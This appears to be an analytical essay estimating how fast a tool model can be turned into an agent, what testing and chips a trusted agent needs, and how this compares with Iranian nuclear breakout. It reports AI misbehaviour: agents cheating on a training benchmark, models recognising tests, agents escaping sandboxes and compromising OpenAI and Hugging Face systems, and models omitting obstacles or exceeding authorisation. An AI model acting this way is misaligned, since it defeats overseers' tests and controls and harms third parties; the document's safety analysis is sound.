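Yang and colleagues ran the conversion on the original base model and on the model after each of Moonshot's three stages. They tried eight amounts of agent training from each of these four starting points. The first was no training, and the second was a single small adjustment using 2²¹ tokens. The other six used 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,016 trajectories, ranging from 2²³ tokens (8.4 million) to 1.5 × 2²⁸ (403 million).

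The base model got its best score with the largest set. The finished tool matched that score after only 100 trajectories, a saving of

(1.5 × 2²⁸) / 2²³ = 1.5 × 2⁵ = 48 times.

Most of the reduction in agent training came from the first stage, the 150 billion tokens of text. A model trained only on that text did worse than the later versions with little or no agent training, but it had caught up with them by 200 trajectories. The last stage, reinforcement learning on the editing step, made the model slightly worse in the loop before any agent training, perhaps because it became too specialised for the question-and-answer format. A highly specialised tool may therefore perform poorly as an agent at first and still become a good one quickly with training.

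Good preparation also produced a better final agent. Yang and colleagues trained both agents on the full training set, then ran each three times on the 500 problems. The agent made from the base model succeeded 484 times with its first completed edit and another 94 times after testing and revising, a success rate of about 39%. The agent made from the finished tool succeeded 605 times and then another 113, or about 48%. Of the 140 extra successes, 121 came from better first repairs and 19 from better recovery. This split is rough because another model labelled the stages of each trajectory, but it suggests that practice at single-turn repair mostly taught the model to repair code. The practice may also have helped with persistence. When the researchers raised the limit on turns, the agent made from the base model stopped improving at about 50 turns, while the one made from the finished tool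 was still improving after 70.

The factor of 48 comes from one test, and the sweep had large gaps between its settings. When trajectories were scarce, the better-prepared models again had a clear lead on newer problems and on problems in nine other programming languages. The base model came closer to them with more trajectories.

A more serious difficulty is that Kimi-Dev was never a pure tool model. Its 150 billion tokens of preparatory text included roughly 40 billion tokens of simulated agent work, which Moonshot made by repeating about 10 billion tokens four times. In the simulations, another Qwen model searched a program's files and opened the ones that looked relevant. The researchers also had it open wrong files on purpose, and inserted a remark that the file didn't need changing. The Qwen model could not run code, but the simulations still gave Kimi-Dev practice in a simple loop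 of looking and editing before its training on Claude's trajectories began. A tool model without that practice might need more than 100 trajectories. Yang and colleagues did not train a version without the simulated work, so it is unknown how much that work reduced the number of trajectories needed.

### The computing bill

The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives the computing for the full set of trajectories:

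6 × 72 billion × 403 million ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, can perform nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that, which is an assumption, the chip gets through about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ in an hour and the job takes about 120 chip-hours. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, put the rental price of an H100 at $2.50 to $3 an hour. On those figures, the training comes to the following:

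| Training | Tokens | FLOP | H100-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trajectories | 8.4 million | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 2.5 | about $7 |
| 5,016 trajectories | 403 million | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 120 | $300–360 |
| All 28 fine-tuning runs in the sweep | 2.8 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 840 | $2,100–2,500 |
| Preparatory text | 150 billion | 6.5 × 10²² | 45,500 | $114,000–137,000 |

Yang and colleagues report that each training run took between several minutes and two hours. About 60 H100s could complete the full set in two hours.

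These costs could easily be off by a factor of two. Halving the assumed efficiency doubles them, and the rule of six omits some of the computation that relates distant parts of a long text, which could add tens of per cent for trajectories of this length. The costs also cover only the computing for the runs in the table. They exclude the fees for having Claude produce the trajectories, building the practice tasks, any failed runs, the later stages of training the tool, and the salaries of people with the skills to do this work, which alone would exceed $360 within a day.

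Preparing the model cost over $110,000 and saved only about $300 to $350 of agent training, so the saving alone would not justify it. The preparation also produced a better repair tool, which became a better agent. A developer that already has such a tool can convert it for the price of a restaurant meal. A developer with only the base model can convert it for a few hundred dollars, but the resulting agent solves about 39% of the problems instead of 48%.

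### Seventy-eight examples

*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used even fewer trajectories, 78. Sixty of the tasks came from the work of programmers and researchers, and the other 18 from changes to public software. Four doctoral students worked through each task with GPT-5, retrying until it succeeded. The trajectories averaged 42,400 tokens, for a total of 3.3 million, less than half the size of Kimi-Dev's set of 100.

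Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open-weight Chinese model with 355 billion parameters, on these 78 examples. Its score on AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks in programming and research, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Fine-tuning a smaller version of the model on the same examples raised its score from 17.0% to 34.3%. The researchers concluded that autonomy comes from a few well-chosen demonstrations rather than large amounts of data.

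But GLM-4.5 was already an agent before the experiment. Its developer had trained it for agentic work, and its tool calls succeeded 90.6% of the time. The experiment therefore measured how much 78 examples can improve an agent, and doesn't show that they could turn a tool model into one.

The size of the improvement is also doubtful. The students recorded their trajectories in the same scaffold used for the test, so part of the gain may come from training with its tools. The example task that Xiao and colleagues give, a Gomoku board game built in five stages, closely matches one of the ten tasks in AgencyBench. On seven other tests of coding and tool use, run in the same scaffold, the average score rose much less, from 42.1% to 45.6%.

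Training on larger datasets gave GLM-4.5 a small gain at best. After training on 10,000 trajectories from a public set for coding agents, it scored 47.8% on AgencyBench, a gain of less than three points. Training it instead on 7,610 trajectories for web agents lowered its score to 36.7%, and training it on 260 coding trajectories lowered it to 29.2%. These datasets came from other tasks and other scaffolds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quantity. It does show that training an agent on whatever trajectories are available can make it worse.

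A 2026 follow-up tested the idea on more models. The CodeArts Model Team (2026), in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, collected agents' attempts at real bug reports and filtered them twice. A simple statistical model threw out attempts that looked like failures, using signs such as the share of tool calls that worked. A language model then graded the remaining attempts section by section, so that a good stretch of work could survive from a poor attempt. This left 752 examples for Python, 391 for Java and 924 for ArkTS, a language for Huawei's phones and other devices. The results on SWE-bench Verified, all with mini-SWE-agent, were these:

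| Starting model | Before training | Ordinary selection | Two-stage filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion parameters | 26.6% | 34.4% | 43.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 106 billion | 42.2% | 43.0% | 48.4% |
| GLM-4.7, 355 billion | 66.8% | 64.8% | 68.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5, 230 billion | 73.8% | 72.8% | 75.8% |

The weakest agent gained almost 17 points and the strongest only two. Much of the small model's improvement came from more often writing commands that would run and finishing and submitting its work. The large models could already do that, but they still improved in areas that their original training had covered little. With the ArkTS examples, the share of GLM-4.7's programs that compiled (passed the language's automatic checks) rose from 43% to 61%.

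A tool model is probably more like the small Qwen model than the large ones, because it would have the most to gain from learning the routine of working in a loop. This training also takes little compute. The small model uses about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so four passes over the 752 examples would have taken about 4.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP even if every example had been the maximum length, which is close to the compute used in Kimi-Dev's $7 run.

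### Where the examples come from

*Kimi-Dev* and *LIMI* both used trajectories from an agent that another company had already built. Kimi-Dev's came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-5 did most of the work recorded in LIMI's 78 examples. The low figures above are therefore for copying an existing agent's behavior, and would not apply to the first developer to attempt a conversion.

The copier also needs tasks for the teacher to work on. To find some, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Next*, examined 102,582 changes that programmers had made to 3,971 Python projects. They ran each project's tests before and after each change, and kept the change only if it made at least one failing test pass and broke nothing. That left 2,308 tasks, or about one for every 44 changes.

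Previously, building a separate copy of the right software for every change had used the most resources. Liang and colleagues instead built one copy for each quarter of a project's history and reused it for all the changes from those three months. The collection took 30 hours and 639 gigabytes of storage, while an earlier one with about as many changes had needed six terabytes.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini then attempted the tasks, and about 3,700 of their trajectories passed a final selection. All of these ended in success, but the researchers deliberately kept some in which a test failed along the way. This addresses the weakness that the ServiceNow and Mila team found in training on flawless trajectories.

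A developer without a teacher would have to find examples elsewhere, and one possible source is the kind of text Moonshot used in preparatory training. Programmers often make a repair as a series of small changes, each with a note explaining it. Moonshot treated the notes as reasoning and the changes as actions, which turned ordinary work records into something like trajectories. These lack the failed attempts and test results found in a real agent's history, and nobody has shown how good an agent trained only on them would be.

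A model can also supply its own examples if it sometimes succeeds, as the base models that Qin and colleagues ran as agents did. A developer could train on those successes or go on to reinforcement learning, which needs no teacher but can become very expensive at large scale. As of December 2026, few developers need to do either, because GLM-4.5 and several other capable agents are free to download, and anyone can run them to produce as many trajectories as their computers allow.

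### Agents that do the training themselves

Most of the remaining cost is skilled labour, and AI agents can now do part of that work. Rank and colleagues gave agents a small base model, one H100 GPU and ten hours to raise the model's score on a particular test. The agents got no training data or starter code, so they had to find data on the internet, write and run the training program, and hand in the result. The experiment used four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven tests covering mathematics, science, programming, creative writing, health advice and function calling.

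In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to solve short programming exercises. It found a public dataset and began training on 203,178 examples, but the job ran out of time after almost six hours. It cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again, then had to find a missing configuration file before the model would load. After one more round of training, the score had risen from 0% to 37.3%. The run took nine hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for Claude, plus less than $30 for the chip.

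The most striking results were in function calling, the skill most relevant to turning a tool model into an agent. Before training, the base models got 1.5% of the calls right on average. Claude Opus 4.6 raised this to 75.9% by training them. GPT-5.1 Codex Max got one Gemma model to 89%, while Google's own post-trained version of that model scored 67%. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt instead of training the models gave a score of only 1.7%.

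But this test asks for only one call at a time. The model receives a request and a description of a function, and must write the call with exactly the right values. In the shop example, this would be like telling the model to run the tests in a certain folder and checking the command it writes. The model doesn't have to work out that it should run the tests, or decide what to do when they fail. Errors would also compound over a long task. A model that wrote 92% of its calls correctly would get 50 in a row right less than 2% of the time.

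The models that Opus 4.6 trained scored a weighted average of 23.2% across all seven tests, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the versions that their developers had post-trained. Rank and colleagues expect reaching about 30% to be fairly easy, because base models often fail by giving their answer in the wrong form, and a little imitation training corrects that. Matching the developers' versions would probably take reinforcement learning or copying from stronger models. The agents also had an easier task than the developers because they trained a separate model for each test, while a developer's version has to do well at everything.

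Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, and one submitted a model that its developer had already post-trained. A model checked for cheating, and any run it caught received the untrained model's score. Opus 4.6 had the best average score and the most violations, with 12 in 84 runs. Any cheating the checker missed would inflate the results.

The agents lacked some ordinary practical knowledge. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents instructions and ready-made programs based on how experienced people prepare data, run training, test the result and keep records. GPT-5.4's average score rose from 23.2% to 26.9%, and the cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 12.1% to 19.6%. Removing the part about testing raised the share of test commands that failed from 7.6% to 22.8%. People who have learned such things, as Vattikonda and colleagues did by trying many settings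 for their web agent, can evidently pass at least some of them on in a form that an agent can use.

An agent without this help can make a model worse. In *FT-Dojo* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the general-purpose agent OpenHands fine-tuned a model to analyse data in tables, and the model's accuracy fell from 32.8% to 23.2%. An agent the researchers designed for fine-tuning raised accuracy from the same 32.8% to 34.5%. It tested each plan on a small sample first to avoid wasting hours on a faulty one.

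In November 2026, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported the best average so far on the tests that Rank and colleagues had assembled. The system draws on a library of more than 300 research papers to list possible training methods, then changes one part of the procedure at a time so that it can tell what helped. With GLM-5.2 as its model it averaged 39.0%, compared with 31.7% for the same model in Claude Code. The main results now stand as follows:

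| Who did the post-training | Function calling | Average of all seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base models) | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 75.9% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with AutoTrainess | 96.8% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 94.4% | 36.2% |
| GLM-5.2 with TrainExplorer | 92.0% | 39.0% |
| The models' own developers | 85.0% | 51.1% |

In March, the best agent had closed 36% of the gap between the base models and the official versions. By November the figure was 72%. On function calling, the three newer systems in the table all beat the developers. Success is still uneven, though, as Kimi K3 in Claude Code had a good overall average of 32.0% but got the models to only 9.7% on function calling.

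All of these studies used small models and trained them for one narrow test at a time. None gave an AI agent a capable tool model and asked it to produce another agent that could finish tasks that take hours. Compute would not be an obstacle. Ten hours on one H100 provides about four times the compute that the finished Kimi-Dev tool needed for its 100 trajectories, although a model of that size would have to be spread over several chips.

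## How long before a new agent can be relied on

Moonshot needed at most two hours of training to turn its repair tool into an agent. Before letting that agent change software that customers depend on, anyone using it would still have to learn how it behaves, limit the damage it could do, and find enough chips to run it. OpenAI and Anthropic held models back for such reasons in 2026, and most of the delays lasted between eleven days and about seven weeks. Both companies had already built many agents, so a newcomer should expect to take longer.

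### From a working agent to a trusted one

Suppose the shop with the missing sales tax wants an agent to maintain its software and pay refunds. Before relying on the agent, the shop needs:

- capability tests, to learn which tasks the agent finishes and how often, since an agent that can fix the sales tax may still get refunds wrong
- tests of whether it stays within its instructions, such as never refunding more than a customer paid, and whether it reports accurately what it did
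- security, so that neither a mistake nor a malicious message from a customer can empty the shop's bank account
- connections to the real order records and payment system, with a way to undo changes
- enough computing to run as many copies as the work requires
- staff who know which results to check and how to stop the agent

Some of these steps can overlap. For example, the shop can train its staff while engineers connect the payment system. But if the agent fails a test, its developer has to change it and test it again. If each round takes three weeks and half of all versions pass, testing takes an average of two rounds, or six weeks. If only a quarter pass, the average rises to 12 weeks.

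OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the process into research, use by the company's own staff, and public release. OpenAI reviews the safety of the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. During research, the model works in a sandbox without internet access. Staff then use it for real work, where it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. Before staff can use it this way, OpenAI tests for specific failures, such as getting around a security restriction, and replays records of past Codex work to see what the new model does with them. For public release, OpenAI adds tests using automated attacks and, for the most capable models, tests by outsiders.

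OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an idea of how much work it takes to check whether a new agent is reliable. It devotes about 50 pages to the model's conduct and how well people can monitor it. One test examines what the model tells users when its search tool is broken, and another examines whether it cheats on a hard problem when deliberately given the chance. Some of this work now begins before the agent is finished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

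### Finding rare failures

An agent that breaks its instructions on one task in 1,000 will look perfect in most small tests. If it does so on a fraction *f* of tasks, the chance that *n* independent tests show no violation is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

To be 95% confident that an agent's violation rate is below one in 1,000 tasks, a tester needs about 3,000 tasks in a row without a violation. At three hours a task, 1,000 copies of the agent could finish them in nine hours. One person checking the records at 15 minutes each would need 750 hours, or about 19 working weeks. Other models can read the records first, but the tester then has to find out how many violations they miss.

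The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves in tests as it does at work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than its predecessor did. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore describes three methods and their limits: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

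Even with monitoring, a failure can take a long time to find. If nobody notices a violation for two months, a two-week trial can end with a clean record even though the agent broke its instructions on the first day.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training, which was supposed to have no internet access, used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The owner of a new agent needs both a monitor that raises the alarm and people with the means and authority to act on it.

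### Delays in 2026

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October to handle more complex tasks with less human help (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within what its user had authorised and how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI held back a working agent because of how it behaved, not because it lacked ability.

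GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after that announcement, and went straight into OpenAI's work and coding products (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Customers got a new top agent two to seven weeks later than planned, depending on when in October the earlier one would have come out. Testing may account for only part of this delay, since GPT-6.2 is a different model and OpenAI may already have been training it.

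The new model also had faults. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex make these omissions much rarer. OpenAI accepted the remaining risk, but another owner might have tested for longer or released GPT-6.1 instead.

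Safety problems also delay training. In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its next model for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: an escape from a test environment in July, and early evidence that the next model might be dangerously good at hacking. After the September incident, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models while its safety measures catch up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

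Anthropic has also set itself a wait of 14 days between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a significantly more capable model may help build the next. Amodei wants to slow the cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems. The time would also be useful for testing, but neither figure is an estimate of how long testing takes. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short. If the cycle ran through six more generations of models, as Häggström supposes, the 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days.

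### How many agents the chips can run

Even a thoroughly tested agent is of limited use if its owner can run only a few copies. The number that can run at once is

agents = chips × speed of each chip / speed one agent needs,

with both speeds in tokens per second. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each producing 500 tokens a second across all the copies it serves, and each agent needs 50. The company can then run 100,000 agents. These speeds are only illustrative, because they vary greatly with the model, the chip and the length of the agent's history.

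OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. At the same speeds, running that many agents would take 1,000 chips. Renting 1,000 H100s at $2.50 to $3 an hour each would cost $60,000 to $72,000 a day, which a large company could afford if the chips were available. An outsider using GPT-6.2 Astra at its list price of $40 per million output tokens would pay $7.20 an hour per agent, plus a charge for the text the agent reads.

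A company that already serves a tool model to the public could use the same chips for agents, but it would have to take them away from its customers. Someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day and gets 500-token answers uses 10,000 tokens a day. An agent that runs all day at 50 tokens a second uses 4.3 million, as much as 432 such people. OpenAI ran into this limit in September, when heavy use of its Astra model led it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

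The limit rises as an owner adds chips and as the chips get faster, and the two gains multiply. If the company with 10,000 chips replaced them with 20,000 that were each twice as fast, it could run 400,000 agents instead of 100,000.

Safety monitoring also uses chips, adding about 20% to the computing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). If that held for the company with its original 10,000 chips, it could run about 83,000 monitored agents instead of 100,000 unmonitored ones.

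### Careful and reckless owners

A careful owner has to wait for the tests, while a reckless one can use the agent as soon as it runs. This difference matters more as conversion gets quicker. If testing takes eight weeks and conversion takes 26, the careful owner needs 34 weeks, about 1.3 times as long as the reckless owner. If conversion takes one week, the careful owner needs nine weeks and the reckless owner needs one. The gap is eight weeks in both cases, but in the second, the reckless owner is the only one using an agent for eight of the nine weeks.

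A careful owner loses less by waiting if it already has an older agent it trusts. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, modelled the wait Amodei proposes and found that it would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by about four months. The effect is modest because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A company testing its first agent has no older one to use, so it gets no benefit from an agent until the tests are done.

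Competition can also make a careful owner less careful. The framework OpenAI adopted in 2025 required adequate safeguards for its more dangerous models before release, and for the most dangerous ones during development as well, but it allowed the company to adjust these requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has discussed a joint voluntary pause with rival laboratories, which would reduce this pressure, but Siddiqui notes that the rivals may find it hard to agree.

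### When haste would backfire

Some people would reply that an untested agent is a danger to whoever uses it, so self-interest should discourage haste. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an escape in July that supports them. OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards in a test of their hacking ability, got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI then lost time pausing training and rebuilding its defences.

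How far such risks deter an owner depends on what failure costs. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, success is worth *B* and failure costs *L*, using it brings an expected gain only when

*p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*).

If a wrong payment costs a bank nine times what a correct one earns, the agent must be right more than 90% of the time to be worth using. A criminal group trying to break into thousands of companies may lose only a little computing time with each failure. If that loss is a thousandth of the gain from a success, a success rate above 0.1% is enough. Damage to other people counts in the owner's calculation only if the owner has to pay for it.

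An owner who could use the agent profitably today may still do better by waiting. Suppose a success gains *B*, a failure loses the same amount, and two months of testing and repair would raise the success rate from 60% to 95%. The expected gain would rise from 0.2*B* (0.6 − 0.4) to 0.9*B* (0.95 − 0.05). Waiting is then better unless the delay destroys nearly three-quarters of the value of success, which it seldom would in ordinary business. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive military advantage within weeks might believe the delay would destroy that much, and might use the untested agent even though it expects many failures.

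## Whether the comparison with nuclear breakout holds

A country that wants a nuclear bomb must produce the explosive material and build a device that sets it off. Breakout figures in the news usually cover only the time needed to produce the material, so a country "a week from breakout" may still be many months from a bomb. Anyone comparing AI with nuclear weapons has to decide whether turning a tool model into an agent is more like producing the material or building the device.

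### Iran's two clocks

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind of atom that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Enrichment raises that share. Fuel for power reactors typically contains less than 5%, and weapons use about 90%. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) gives separate US estimates for the material and the device.

Under the 2015 deal, Iran's declared plants would have needed at least a year to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits in 2019. In March 2022 a State Department official put the time at as little as a week. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week".

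The estimated time to build a device changed much less. When negotiators concluded the deal, US intelligence agencies thought Iran would need a year to build one ready for an explosive test. In April 2022 a State Department official still estimated about a year, allowing for gaps in Iran's knowledge. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, said "several months" in March 2023, but did not explain his assumptions.

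A country can work on the device while it is still enriching the uranium. If the two jobs overlap completely, a bomb takes

max(material time, device time),

and if one follows the other, it takes the sum. The US estimate from the time of the deal assumed overlap, so two one-year jobs added up to one year. If the device still takes a year, cutting the material time from a year to a week doesn't bring an overlapping programme any closer to a bomb. It does shorten the warning that other countries get, because a government could do the device work in secret and leave the final enrichment, which inspectors watch, to the last week.

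Even national leaders confuse the time needed to enrich uranium for a bomb with the time needed to make the bomb. In March 2026 President Trump suggested that Iran had needed only "two weeks to four weeks" to make a nuclear weapon. Experts interviewed for Scientific American's *Iran was nowhere close to a nuclear bomb, experts say* thought this unlikely. With a fully working complex, Iran could have finished the enrichment in weeks, but it would then have had to turn the uranium from a gas into metal, shape the metal and build explosives around it.

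### Estimates since the 2025 strikes

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again in February 2026. Ynetnews' *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* gives US intelligence estimates of how long Iran would need to produce both the material and the device for a bomb. The estimate was about three to six months before the June strikes and nine months to a year afterwards, and it was unchanged in May 2026. Because the material would have taken less than a week before the strikes, nearly all of the three to six months must have been for the device. That is closer to Milley's figure than to the State Department's.

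Later estimates come from outside government. The physicist James Acton puts the time at less than a year, and possibly "substantially less", in Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (August 2026).

Outsiders can't check any of this on the ground. In November, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, did not know exactly where an enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan was, or whether it held nuclear material. Three days later, Iran said that inspectors would stay out of the bombed sites until the war ended permanently. According to Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, there was still no verified evidence that Iran had used the inspectors' absence to move closer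 to a bomb.

Even the time needed to build the device is uncertain. The physicist John Holdren notes in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that respectable estimates run from a month to a year once the material is in hand. The range is this wide even though governments have watched Iran's programme for decades. There is no reason to expect a more precise estimate of how long it would take to convert a frontier tool model, which no developer has publicly attempted.

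### What the breakout figure leaves out

The Congressional Research Service concludes that breakout time "does not accurately measure Tehran's nuclear weapons capability". The one-year figure assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, but the US government long thought that Iran was more likely to enrich uranium for a bomb at secret ones.

Negotiators used the figure anyway because it gave them one number to bargain over. A State Department official called it a useful metric for setting US goals and said it had helped in "selling" the deal politically. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the National Security Council under President Obama, said a year was meant to give other countries enough time to organise a response.

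Estimates for AI have the same weakness, because they assume that outsiders know which models a developer has and what it has already done with them. If the developer has secretly trained and stored an agent version, its breakout time is close to zero, whatever the public estimate. Wolfsthal's explanation also applies to AI, because a short breakout time is dangerous mainly when it is shorter than the time others need to notice and respond.

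### How much of the work is already done

Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90% is in getting to 60%. In *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, Goldston (2026) measured this work in separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Iran had used about 55,330 units to produce the stockpile and needed only 564 more to take all of it to 90%, so about 99% of the work was done.

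Counting atoms shows why. Natural uranium contains about 1,277 other uranium atoms for every nine atoms of uranium-235. At 60% enrichment it contains six for every nine, and at 90% it contains one. Enrichment to 60% therefore removes 1,271 of the 1,276 atoms that must be removed to reach 90%. The effort follows the same pattern, though it isn't exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed. Holdren, who used a target of 93% and somewhat different assumptions, found that 97% of the work was done by 60%. Even for ordinary reactor fuel, at 5%, 71% of the work has been done.

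A trained tool model resembles that reactor fuel because most of the work needed to make a restricted product has already gone into a legal one. The remaining share, measured in computing, can be even smaller than Iran's 1%. It was less than 0.001% for the small web agent that Vattikonda and colleagues trained. Kimi-Dev's full set of agent trajectories took about 1/370 as much computing as its preparatory text alone. DeepSeek's post-training share is far larger, at more than 10%, but it covers much besides agency.

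But the share of work left is a poor guide to the time left. One cascade, a linked group of 175 of Iran's main enrichment centrifuges, would take 25 days to finish the material for one weapon, and ten cascades would take two and a half days. Neither figure includes work on the device itself, which requires different skills and equipment. Barak's 99.9% had the same weakness because it counted operations and left out the time people spend on the work.

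### The stages side by side

Iran's stockpile gave it a head start that few other countries have, whereas anyone can get a head start in AI by downloading an open-weight model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Using a different index, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

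Training a frontier model from scratch takes far longer. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and the company released Grok 4 in July 2025, so a newcomer with billions of dollars needed about two years to join the leading developers. A newcomer with less money would need longer, if it could catch up at all.

The table compares these starting points with Iran's case. Sources differ on how long a device would take to build, so the table uses several. It also uses the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*, which distinguishes a crude device from a warhead that fits on a missile.

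| Stage | Iran's nuclear programme | Developer with its own frontier tool model | Group with an open-weight model | Newcomer with no model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main input | Uranium for one weapon: at least a year under the 2015 deal, under a week by May 2025 (Congressional Research Service) | Trained model: no wait | Trained model: a download, about three months behind the leaders (Raschka) | Trained model: about two years (xAI's record) |
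| Last technical step | Device: about a year, or several months (Congressional Research Service); a month to a year (Holdren) | Agent training: up to two hours if it can copy another agent (Yang and colleagues); otherwise unknown | Up to two hours (Yang and colleagues); none if the model is already an agent | Up to two hours once it has a model and an agent to copy; otherwise unknown |
| Testing | Explosive test: not part of the device estimates. Missile warhead: a year or more in all (Arms Control Association) | Two to seven weeks, going by OpenAI's delay in 2026 | Unknown, probably longer | Unknown, probably longest |
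| Multiplying | Material for each further weapon: 25 days with one cascade (Goldston) | Minutes per copy, while chips last | Minutes per copy, on rented chips | Minutes per copy, on the chips that trained the model |
| Chance of detection | Good for enrichment at inspected plants; poorer for device work, which lasts months (Arms Control Association) | Poor: the last step lasts hours | Poor: the last step lasts hours and can happen anywhere | Good during two years of building and training, then poor |

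The two hours cover only the computing time for Kimi-Dev's agent training. Testing may not account for all of OpenAI's delay. The copying times follow from the size of a model's file, and the entries for detecting AI are inferences from how long each step takes and how much equipment it needs.

### Slow and fast steps in the opposite order

Both technologies begin with slow, large-scale work, but they differ in how much remains afterwards. Iran spent years enriching uranium in halls full of centrifuges, and an AI developer spends months training a model in a data centre. By 2025 Iran could have finished enriching the uranium for a bomb in a week, but building the bomb would still have taken months and required separate expertise in metalwork, explosives and precise timing. A developer with a good tool model needs no comparable second expertise to run an agent, because training the model also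 produced most of what the agent needs.

If Iran had already finished the device in secret, the quick enrichment would have been its last step apart from converting the enriched gas to metal, which the IAEA estimated would take one to three weeks. A bomb would then have been about as close as the material clock indicated. But the device would still have taken months of earlier work separate from enrichment, whereas training a tool model already produces most of an agent.

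Know-how is also easier to pass on in AI than in nuclear weapons work. David Albright, a former UN inspector, thinks Israel's killing of Iranian nuclear scientists made it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. "Knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed," he told Ynetnews. Experienced staff matter in training agents too, but they can write much of what they know into code, training settings and recorded trajectories, which others can download and use.

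Counting only the last step, making an agent takes far less time than nuclear breakout. Two hours of training is about 360 times shorter than the lowest estimate Holdren gives for building a device, and more than 4,000 times shorter than the highest. The gap would remain wide even if preparing the training run took a week.

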